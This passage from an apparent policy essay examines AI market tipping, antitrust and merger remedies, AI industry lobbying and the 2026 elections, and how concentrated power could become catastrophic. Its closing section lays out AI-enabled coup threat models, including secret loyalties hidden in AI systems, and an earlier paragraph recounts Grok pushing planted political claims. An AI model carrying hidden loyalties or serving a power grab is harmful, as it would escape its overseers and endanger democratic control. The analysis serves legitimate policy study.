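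A legal duty may take years to have any effect. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that 56 formal requests for interoperability with one mobile platform had led to no working solutions. Companies can also withhold products. In 2024, Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones, blaming the DMA's interoperability rules.

Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, is more flexible. In September 2026 the Commission published guidelines on how it applies the article to companies that exclude rivals. Under the guidelines, a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant, but the Commission will also consider network effects, switching costs, data and control of a group of linked products. Mayer Brown adds that a company may break the law by restricting access to an interface it built for outsiders, even if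 rivals could manage without it. This could help an independent developer whose AI agent needs access to an office suite. The company must still dominate some market, but the guidelines can apply to one that dominates an old market while a new one is still competitive.

The Commission had already taken this approach to WhatsApp. Meta had changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to keep out rival AI assistants, while Meta AI remained in the app. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures in December 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the rivals' access, after a preliminary finding that Meta had abused its dominance. The Commission has not yet reached a final decision.

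An interim order requires evidence of a likely infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Uncertainty about lock-in, which slows ordinary cases, could therefore justify the Commission acting within months. A quick judgement may be wrong, and if Meta eventually wins, it will have had to admit competitors that it was entitled to exclude. But that mistake would probably be easier to reverse than the disappearance of rival assistants.

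### Remedies aimed at AI

**Data sharing** targets the data feedback loop and, in theory, removes the cause of tipping in data-driven markets. It would help less in AI if Korinek and Vipra are right that user data is secondary. A search index may be more valuable, because chatbots use one to look up current information. Judge Mehta let AI developers qualify for some of Google's search data, which may have helped competition in AI more than general sharing of chatbot conversations would.

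The data most useful to a rival is also the hardest to anonymise. If a million people type the same query, sharing it reveals little about any of them, but a rival probably has enough examples of it already. A query that only three people have typed could help a rival much more, but it might include a name and an illness. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot often reveal more than searches do.

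Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that sharing user data would not reduce the dominant firm's incentive to innovate. In their model, however, this data is a free by-product of the service. AI developers also pay experts to write and grade answers, and would have less reason to do so if competitors received the results. A sharing rule should therefore cover records of ordinary use but exclude data that a developer paid people to produce.

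**Interoperability and portability** rules target switching costs and bundling. Portability would let users take an agent's memories to a competing service, and interoperability would let competing agents connect to email and other services. The main risk is security, since each company with access to someone's bank account or messages could leak data or enable fraud. A platform owner can also use security as a pretext for keeping rivals out. One solution would be to have an independent body certify agents and to require platforms to admit any agent that passes.

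**Limits on partnerships between cloud companies and developers** are meant to prevent foreclosure. A regulator could forbid exclusive contracts, require equal access to scarce chips, or stop a cloud company from passing a developer's secrets to its own AI team. The FTC has used similar conditions elsewhere. In October 2026 it proposed to let the advertising group Publicis buy the data company LiveRamp if Publicis gave rivals equal access for five years, kept customers' data separate and accepted independent audits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026).

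Banning cloud companies from investing in AI developers could make the industry more concentrated. In the entry model, a market of size 100 supports four developers when training costs 4. If developers lost cheap capital from cloud companies and the cost of training rose to 6, the market would support only three. Rules on the terms of a partnership avoid most of this problem, but a regulator has to monitor complicated contracts to enforce them.

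**Merger control** can stop a company from buying its future rivals or the inputs they need. Blocking a merger beforehand avoids the difficulty of separating the businesses years later. The FTC did not block Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, then sued to undo it in 2020. It lost in 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, given competition from apps such as TikTok.

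In April 2026 the Commission published draft merger guidelines that would let it object when a deal entrenches a dominant position, for example by giving a company assets that make it harder for rivals to enter the market. American policy has been more permissive. According to Mondaq, the Department of Justice cleared the merger of the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock in February 2026 without conditions, reflecting a view that AI image generators would compete with them. Britain's competition authority cleared it only on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold.

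Many AI deals avoid merger control. American notification rules apply to purchases of shares or assets, so a company can hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without notifying regulators. Mondaq cites Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq as a prominent example. The FTC is examining whether companies design such deals to avoid review, but it has not yet acted against one. In Britain, the authorities treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it.

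Stricter rules on acquisitions could discourage people from founding companies. Suppose a start-up costs $60 million and has a 10% chance of becoming an independent company worth $500 million and a 30% chance of being sold to a larger company for $100 million. The expected return is $80 million if sales are allowed but only $50 million if they are banned, so a complete ban would make the start-up unprofitable on average. The Commission's draft includes a safe harbour for some purchases of innovative start-ups if at least three comparable competitors remain.

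**Public computing capacity** is meant to reduce the cost of training. Governments could buy chips and lend them to universities, small companies and independent testers. But the €20 billion fund the EU has planned for large AI data centres is only about 3% of Anthropic's computing commitments alone. That could support research and specialised models, but probably not a lasting competitor at the frontier. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the chips soon became obsolete, and Nvidia and TSMC would gain more business. Officials would also gain the power to decide who could train a model.

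None of these measures would do much about a developer that pulled ahead by automating its research. A government could address that lead directly by making the dominant developer license its models or research methods to competitors. The closest precedent is the compulsory licensing of AT&T's patents in 1956. However, forced licensing would give developers less reason to invest in discoveries they would have to share, and each licensee would be another company that might leak or misuse a dangerous model.

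## How economic dominance becomes political power

An antitrust remedy works only if the government can still impose it on the dominant firm. The fifth premise of the argument is that a dominant AI company could gain political power faster than institutions could check it. A company can convert economic power into political power in several ways, some of which cost it almost nothing.

### The channels of influence

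The most visible way for a company to turn wealth into political power is to spend money on politics. It can pay lobbyists to argue its case to officials. In the United States, it can also give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buy votes, by doing research and drafting that the legislators have no time for. This help affects which causes advance, even if no legislator changes their mind.

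Officials also need information that only the industry has. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills relating to AI in the current session, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the American watchdog group POGO. Anyone who drafts a rule on testing frontier models has to know what those models can do, but developers keep their best models and much of the evidence private. A developer can therefore influence the rule by choosing what to explain, without stating anything false.

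A government's threat to punish a company is weaker when the government depends on that company as a supplier. Suppose punishing an AI company would bring $300 million in public benefits, but ministries would lose $500 million while rebuilding their systems without it. The company can safely ignore the threat. If a second supplier could take over at a cost of $100 million, the government would gain by carrying out the threat.

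A company that answers people's questions can also influence what they believe about politics. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results that favoured one candidate, and found that this could shift their preferences by 20% or more. Many of the participants were Americans judging Australian politicians they had never heard of, so the effect is probably smaller in a familiar contest. The owners of AI assistants have a similar opportunity. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. People noticed quickly because Grok was posting in public, but a subtler bias in private conversations would be much harder to detect.

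Finally, a company can threaten to invest elsewhere. Governments want jobs and tax revenue, so they may soften a rule before anyone asks them to. In AI this threat is strongest before a company builds a data centre and much weaker afterwards, because the company can't move the building. It also fails where voters don't want the investment. In 2026, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

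### Zingales's loop

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, described how these advantages could reinforce one another. He called the result the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money.

Zingales assumes that contracts and laws are incomplete. They can't specify who gets the profit in every situation, so firms can gain by influencing how officials and judges fill the gaps. Market power makes this easier because a dominant firm can spend and promise more. For example, an official who hopes for a job in industry will value the goodwill of a firm that is likely to last. He notes that at the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup's promises were worth little because it might have collapsed, while JPMorgan Chase's remained credible.

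Market power also gives a firm more reason to seek political influence, because it has more to lose. Zingales thinks firms most fear losing their market power to the state when they owe it to luck or an early start. A government could give such a position to someone else without destroying much of its value. A firm would hold this kind of position if it were the sole owner of the winning technology in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

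The loop between profit and political power escalates only if each round adds more profit than the last. Suppose a firm spends 10% of any extra profit on politics, and each dollar spent brings in $5 of further profit. An initial gain of $100 then leads to another $50, then $25, and the total never exceeds $200. If each dollar brought in $12 instead, the gains would grow from $100 to $120 to $144, and so on. Zingales does not estimate these returns. He argues that the danger depends on conditions outside the market, including the independence of judges and prosecutors, the state of the media, campaign finance law and the dominant ideology.

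American history suggests that reformers can break the loop, though restoring democratic control took them about 40 years. Legal campaign spending peaked relative to the size of the economy at the end of the nineteenth century, when railway and oil magnates bribed politicians openly. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914. New Deal laws then broke up banks and corporate pyramids in the 1930s, and vigorous antitrust enforcement followed.

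Political power can also precede economic dominance. A commentary from AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the danger of governments gaining effective control of companies. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, found suggestive evidence that rulers who already held concentrated political power gave regulatory privileges to selected businesses, whose markets then became more concentrated and more profitable. Preventing AI markets from tipping would not stop a government from creating a dominant AI company through such privileges.

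### A limit to political protection

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) model the loop formally in *Market Competition and Political Influence* and find that it has a limit. In the model, two firms compete repeatedly, and each can invest to lower its costs while it is in the market. A self-interested policymaker can exclude the lagging firm by setting a minimum technology standard that only the leader meets, and the leader gives the policymaker a share of the resulting profit.

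Suppose, as in the earlier model of entry, that each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1. Nobody would buy at a price of 100, and the weaker firm's cost is 60 per unit. Protection is worth to the leader its profit as a monopolist minus its profit with a rival.

| Leader's cost per unit | Profit as a protected monopolist | Profit with a rival | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 178 | 222 |
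| 50 | 625 | 400 | 225 |
| 40 | 900 | 711 | 189 |
| 30 | 1,225 | 1,111 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

A small technical lead makes protection slightly more valuable to the leader, so at first market power and political favour grow together. With a larger lead, the leader needs less help. When its cost falls to 20, the rival can't sell anything even without a standard, so the policymaker has nothing left to offer the leader.

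The policymaker wants to keep being paid, so she would withdraw protection if the leader got too far ahead. The rival could then invest and perhaps catch up, which would make her protection valuable again. Callander and colleagues call this managed competition. But the leader foresees this and stops investing just before its lead is large enough for her to withdraw protection. The market ends up with one protected firm whose technology no longer improves, and that technology is usually worse than it would have been if the policymaker had promised to protect the firm forever.

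In a variation, the excluded firm eventually leaves for good, and the market still ends as a monopoly. The policymaker then loses her leverage, and the leader invests more than either an ordinary monopolist or a firm with a rival would.

A safety rule that only the leading AI developer could meet would work much like the standard in this model. The model implies that politicians have a selfish reason to limit how far they favour such a developer. But this restraint limits only the dominance that comes from political protection. If automated research took a developer to the bottom row of the table, the developer would hold the whole market without protection, and politicians would have no leverage from threatening to withdraw it. The model also leaves out voters and gives the policymaker no power to tax the leader or break it up.

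### Whether mergers raise lobbying

In theory, a more concentrated industry could lobby either more or less. Suppose that a rule is worth $10 million to an industry and that winning it takes $5 million of lobbying. Five equal firms would gain $2 million each, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If four of them merged, the new firm would gain $8 million and would be willing to pay. But a merger can also reduce lobbying. Two firms that each spend $3 million competing for the same subsidy would have no reason to keep doing so after merging.

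In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti use a model to show that a merger can raise or lower political spending. They also combined data on American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. Mergers were associated with more lobbying, and there was some evidence that they were also associated with larger contributions.

This association between mergers and lobbying supports the first half of Zingales's loop, in which market power leads to political activity, but it does not prove that the mergers caused the lobbying. An expanding firm may do more of both, and a firm may lobby to get its merger approved. The study also does not measure the return on lobbying, which determines whether the loop fades or grows.

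### AI lobbying in 2025 and 2026

AI lobbying has grown quickly. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% a few years earlier. The count includes anyone who reported working on AI even once, so it is a better indicator of how many interests AI affects than of how strong AI companies are. Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

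Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together employed 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or about one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. POGO puts their combined total higher, at about $7.5 million, and calculates that it rose by 61% in a year. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to the different accounting methods that companies may use. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that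 Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. So far, the AI developers have a smaller presence in Washington than the older technology companies.

The AI industry's lobbying has had mixed results. The industry failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said regulation had otherwise changed little and credited the lobbying. She may be right, but the Trump administration already favoured light rules, so regulation might have changed little even without the lobbying.

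### The November 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and received part of its money from Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

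Those win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, used the same approach to improve its record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

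Crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the day after the election, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. About $64 million of the committees' spending in close races was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total is weak evidence about AI money. In the general election, the AI committees spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her race. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

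Leading the Future did better in primaries, where it thought advertising could do more to shape candidates' views on AI. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but in June he lost his primary for a seat in Congress. The victory led to protests from OpenAI's employees, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million.

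Winning candidates did not always do what their supporters wanted, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

These results can't show how much the money helped, since nobody knows how the candidates would have done without it. Donors also tend to spend most where the race is close, and the Democrats won control of Congress in a national swing. But the elections show that AI money could not overcome an unfriendly electorate. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and two candidates who had written AI laws, one in Colorado and one in California, won seats in the House.

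An industry can prevent regulation even if the candidates it supports don't win most elections. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the US Senate, so 41 reliable opponents can block a law that most voters want. The ability to block new rules would be most useful to a company that is already dominant.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is perhaps the most extreme case of a business acquiring political power. It received a 15-year monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600. Zingales recounts that when Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough shares in the new firm to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for a renewal of its monopoly. With further lobbying and bribes, it kept the monopoly until 1813 for most goods and 1833 for tea.

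In India the Company went much further. After military victories in 1757 and 1764 it became the effective ruler of Bengal, where it collected taxes and monopolised the grain trade. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. Drought struck Bengal in 1769, and a year later the Company raised its already heavy land tax. Zingales estimates that the resulting famine killed more than 10 million people, although some historians think the number was far lower.

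The British state took control of the East India Company in stages. A financial crisis in 1772 forced the Company to ask for a rescue, which Parliament granted with conditions the next year. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of the Company's political affairs. The Company lost its remaining trade in 1833. Following the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army, nearly a century after the Company first ruled Bengal.

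In Britain, the East India Company corrupted Parliament but never replaced it. The Company's privileges depended on charters that expired, so Parliament had regular opportunities to change the terms, and it acted decisively once the Company needed money. The people of Bengal had no such protection. The case therefore supports the claim that institutions can be disastrously slow to act, but not that a rich company can permanently escape its own government's control. A government could control a modern AI company more easily in one respect, since the company has no army and many of its data centres are in its home country. But the company might also gain power in years instead of decades.

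### Alibaba and swift discipline

China dealt with the online retailer Alibaba far faster. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised Chinese financial regulators. In early November, the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due. The listing would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Ma later gave up control of Ant.

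Alibaba's wealth and enormous number of users did not protect it, because the Communist Party controlled the courts, the regulators and the press. The case is strong evidence that economic power does not automatically become political power. It is less reassuring as a model, because a government that can humble a company within weeks could also use that company for its own purposes.

Democracies can act quickly too. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the American government used export controls in June 2026 to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model because of concerns about cybersecurity. This shows that the state can still restrain a frontier developer. But according to the policy analyst Gregory Allen, American officials have mostly decided company by company instead of setting general rules. A company whose product depends on an official's goodwill has a strong reason to seek political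 influence, which is how Zingales's loop begins.

### Objections to the political premise

Companies spend surprisingly little on politics given how much governments control, a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. Anthropic's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 for every $8,000 of revenue. Suppose a $10 million campaign had a 5% chance of winning a rule worth $1 billion to a company. The campaign would return $50 million on average, and the company should keep spending until the returns fell. Companies stop much earlier than this, which suggests that money usually buys less than critics fear. This weakens the fifth premise to the extent that it relies on lobbying and campaign money. It is much weaker evidence against influence through expertise or dependence, because a government that can't do without a supplier may give way without being lobbied.

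Companies also lobby against one another. Public First and Leading the Future spent millions opposing each other in the Bores race, and White observes that the AI industry is split over how government should regulate it. Such rivalry weakens the fifth premise, but only while the second premise is false. If one developer took over the market, its opponents would lose the revenue that pays for their campaigns. Rivals may also agree on matters that affect them all, such as cheap electricity for data centres, and then nobody in the industry funds the other side.

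A competitive industry can also capture its regulator. None of the five equal firms in the earlier example would pay $5 million alone for a rule worth $2 million to it, but they could form an association and pay $1 million each. Farmers and doctors have long organised in this way, though an association has to stop members from enjoying the benefits without paying. This objection does not refute the fifth premise, but it makes that premise depend less on the second, because five AI developers that agreed on a rule could press for it almost as effectively as one.

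## When concentrated power becomes a catastrophic risk

Extreme power concentration differs from ordinary wealth or influence in how few people hold the power, how much of society they control, and whether anyone else can check that power or take it back.

| Who holds power | How few | What they control | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of a country's only cement company | One family | One product | Courts, legislators or a new competitor |
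| A dominant AI supplier under a working government | Some executives and large shareholders | A tool that most employers and ministries depend on | Courts or legislators, at a cost that rises with dependence |
| An entrenched ruler with an AI workforce and army | One person and a small circle | Law, force and most of the economy | Perhaps only a foreign power |

The AI supplier is the difficult case because it would become more like the ruler if courts and police came to rely on its systems so heavily that no official could enforce a judgment against it.

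Past tyrannies often met the first two tests but were not permanent. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and no Cambodian court or election could stop them, but a Vietnamese invasion did. The test of how much a group controls is also hard to meet. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the world's important decisions, so a group that seized even the most powerful government would still be far from making them all.

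### Inequality under a working government

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a milder danger in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). He set out two extremes. In one, competition makes AI cheap and available everywhere, and small businesses get the same tools as large ones. In the other, a few AI firms dominate, their owners get most of the returns, and companies with less access to the best systems fall steadily behind. Barr said he was not predicting the second outcome.

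He returned to the subject at Yale University on 12 November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, he said that labour's share of American national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the end of the Second World War until 2001.

AI can't explain most of that fall, which began two decades before ChatGPT. Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026) reports that Barr saw relatively little displacement of workers by AI so far and attributed part of the decline to measurement problems. But he also said the decline had been especially steep over the past year.

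Market concentration can lower labour's share of income even if no company changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose companies that use AI heavily pay 30% of their income to workers, and all others pay 65%. If the heavy users grow from 10% of the economy to 30%, labour's share falls from 61.5% to 54.5%. Barr expects a shift of this kind if only large businesses can afford the best AI.

Competition has prevented the worst of this so far. The Tribune quotes Barr as saying that because of it, "access to AI remains fairly broad", and that small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. But access to AI does not give people a share in the companies that make it. In July Barr had already cautioned that competition alone would not reduce inequality, because labour and capital markets determine who gets the gains.

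Barr's speeches are weak evidence that AI markets will tip, because he took that part of his argument from Korinek and Vipra, but they are better evidence that a senior official thinks the harm would be serious. He treats the harm as societal because he assumes throughout that governments can still respond with taxes, training and competition policy.

### When powerful institutions stop needing people

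In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove one of the main reasons governments look after their citizens. In their view, powerful institutions invest in people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can threaten an institution's hold on power, through votes or revolt.

Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises a student's lifetime taxes by $15,000. Even a selfish government would pay for it. If AI did most skilled work and the extra taxes fell to $3,000, the same year of schooling would lose $7,000, and the government would pay for it only if voters insisted or officials cared. Drago and Laine likewise argue that even if parents always prefer human teachers, that preference gives the state no reason to fund schools.

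Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxes on their people's work. Outcomes in these states have varied. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. According to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty.

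Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, which led rulers to provide public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect a revolt early and autonomous weapons could defeat it. A ruler could also withdraw concessions made under threat once the threat was gone.

Norway is the best counterexample. It saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti which found that oil made most countries less democratic, but not those where democracy was already strong. Countries with good institutions can therefore be fairly hopeful about AI, provided those institutions still work when the money arrives.

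Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and a large rise in that share would suggest that the state was coming to depend on AI companies instead of workers. The share can show how a government's incentives have changed, but it is a poor guide to whether the government will follow them. By their figures, Norway, one of the world's richest countries, gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five poorest, gets about a third from mining.

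Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They pay little tax on work and seldom riot, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. One could answer that pensioners have never had to rely on votes alone, since they have working children and once paid taxes themselves. A society in which nearly everyone relied on votes alone would be new. Rentier states are only a rough guide to it, because they still need foreigners to buy their oil and engineers to extract it.

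### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from states to the economy and culture. It argues that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. Officials interpret the law, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and consumers decide what companies make. If AI takes over these roles, people can still vote and shop, but they lose the less visible influence that came from being needed.

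In this account, competition drives the process. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. A state that keeps people in its army and civil service fears falling behind a rival that replaces them with AI. The process can therefore continue even if nobody wants the outcome. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit on political influence, which makes it harder for the state to protect workers.

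Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If household income doubled in an economy that grew twentyfold, people would live better than today, but the share of the world's resources they direct would fall to a tenth of what it was. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities, even in a booming economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A family whose income rose from $50,000 to $100,000 would fall $20,000 short if this competition raised the cost of its basic needs from $20,000 to $120,000.

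Power may not end up with a few people. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that much of it will pass to AI systems that no person directs. Humans would then permanently lose control over the future. That would be a catastrophe, but not extreme power concentration, because no small group of people would hold the power.

One weakness of these gradual scenarios is that they depend on many conditions holding at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed in hospitals, power stations and the police, those people would keep their leverage. The scenarios also assume that voters will go years without using the power they still have. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each remedy shifts the burden to another part of society. If people use the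 state to protect their incomes, for example, companies have more reason to capture the state.

None of this requires a tipped market. Drago and Laine expect several AI powers to compete, because they think progress will be too gradual to give an overwhelming lead to the first developer that automates its research. Five developers competing on price could make workers redundant as thoroughly as a single dominant one could.

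A monopoly might even slow the replacement of workers by AI. Suppose AI can do two equally common jobs at a running cost of $5 an hour, and employers pay people $50 an hour for one and $20 for the other. Competition would push the price of AI toward $5, and both groups of workers would lose their jobs. A monopolist that had to charge all employers the same price would earn more at $49 than at $19, so the workers paid $20 would keep their jobs.

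A tipped market does not by itself lead to catastrophe, since a country with Norway's institutions could tax the monopolist and share the proceeds. But tipping would make a bad outcome more likely, because a government that depended on a single AI company for most of its revenue would have to please that company, which would not be necessary if the revenue came from ten.

### The ownership of capital

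In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered what would happen to wealth if machines could replace workers completely. In 2013, Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when investments grow faster than the economy. Critics replied that as capital accumulates, its returns fall and wages rise, because a second digger is little use to a company with one driver. Trammell and Patel accepted that this had held in the past but argued that it would stop once machines could work without drivers.

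Suppose 100 million people work alongside machines that do exactly the same jobs, and everyone's output is worth the same.

| Machines, in millions of workers' output | Total output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

No worker's wage falls in this example. But the economy grows fiftyfold between the first row and the last, and all the growth goes to the owners of machines. The return on each new machine never declines, so owners have no reason to stop adding them.

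Whether ownership then concentrates among fewer people depends on how much of their earnings different owners reinvest. Suppose that all capital earns 10% a year, that one group owns a tenth of it and reinvests 80% of its earnings, and that everyone else reinvests 20%. The group's wealth grows by 8% a year and everyone else's by 2%. After 50 years the group owns about 66% of all capital, and after 100 years about 97%. If both reinvested the same proportion, the group's share would stay at a tenth. Trammell and Patel think the rich would own a growing share, since they save more and can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't.

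Trammell and Patel therefore proposed a steeply progressive tax on capital. In the example, the tax would have to take 75% of the group's earnings to stop its share from growing. They wanted countries to coordinate the tax, because investors would move their money out of any country that imposed it alone.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied that people will still want things made by other people. Restaurants and concerts could then provide jobs long after machines could do the work better. That is plausible, but it concerns workers' income more than their power. If the owners of capital spent 5% of their income on human services in an economy twenty times today's size, workers as a group would earn as much as the whole economy produces now. They would be prosperous, but their income would depend almost entirely on what the rich chose to buy.

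Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay on different grounds. He doubted that property rights would survive, or that people would still be in charge, if machines surpassed humans at everything. If he is right, who owns the machines may matter less than whether anyone controls them.

Concentrated wealth does not by itself meet the three tests. According to Asianet Newsable, the richest 1% of American households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the country's wealth. This group includes more than a million households, which have no common plan and compete with one another in business and politics. A new tax could take much of their wealth, so the concentration is reversible as long as governments can collect such a tax.

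The argument also doesn't depend on the market tipping. Even if the machines belonged to the shareholders of a hundred competing firms, workers' share of income would still approach zero. Tipping would reduce the number of owners, which would make it easier for them to act together.

A more extreme version does depend on monopoly. 80,000 Hours considers whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If it started with 1% of the world's resources and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 5%, it would hold 99% after about 26 years. If it grew by only 10% a year, it would take almost 200 years. To sustain such a gap, the leader would probably need exclusive access to the best AI for the whole period, while other countries could stop trading with it, steal its methods or threaten it with force. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario speculative and accepts that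 many complications make it less likely.

### Seizing power with AI

A coup needs officers to give the orders, soldiers to carry them out, and most of the remaining forces to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen if a small group could use AI systems instead of these people. They identified three conditions that would make a coup easier.

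- Institutions use AI systems that are openly loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law.
- Someone has given AI systems secret loyalties, which others find hard to detect.
- A few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. But that record may be a poor guide to the risk if armed forces come to consist mainly of machines, because it comes from a time when soldiers could refuse orders.

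The proposed safeguards try to restore the possibility that someone will refuse an illegal order. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls for military AI to have principles against attacking civilians, and for extreme actions to require permission from several independent people. The independence of these people matters more than their number. If each of three officials had a 10% chance of approving an illegal order, and they judged independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.1%. If all three took advice from the same biased AI system, the chance could be close to 10%.

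Developers could let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, improve security so that nobody can tamper with training, and protect employees who report wrongdoing. 80,000 Hours also suggests sharing the most capable systems with legislators and auditors when a wider release would be dangerous. None of these measures has a track record of stopping a determined insider, and a person with enough authority might remove them.

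Concentrated power can become a catastrophic risk without a tipped market. A president could order an army to buy AI systems from four competing companies and require that the systems all obey him personally. Rulers held absolute power long before there were technology companies, and a state can requisition what it does not own. Strengthening a government against a dominant company can increase this danger, because the same oversight that restrains executives gives officials more control over AI.

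Tipping could still help a company's leaders, or a spy on its staff, seize power. If every ministry and regiment used one developer's model, a secret loyalty built into that model would reach all of them. With three suppliers, it would reach about a third, but plotters would have three companies where they could try to plant one. A third may also be enough to seize power. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest not to intervene. Having several suppliers is safer mainly if their systems can detect and resist one another's misuse.

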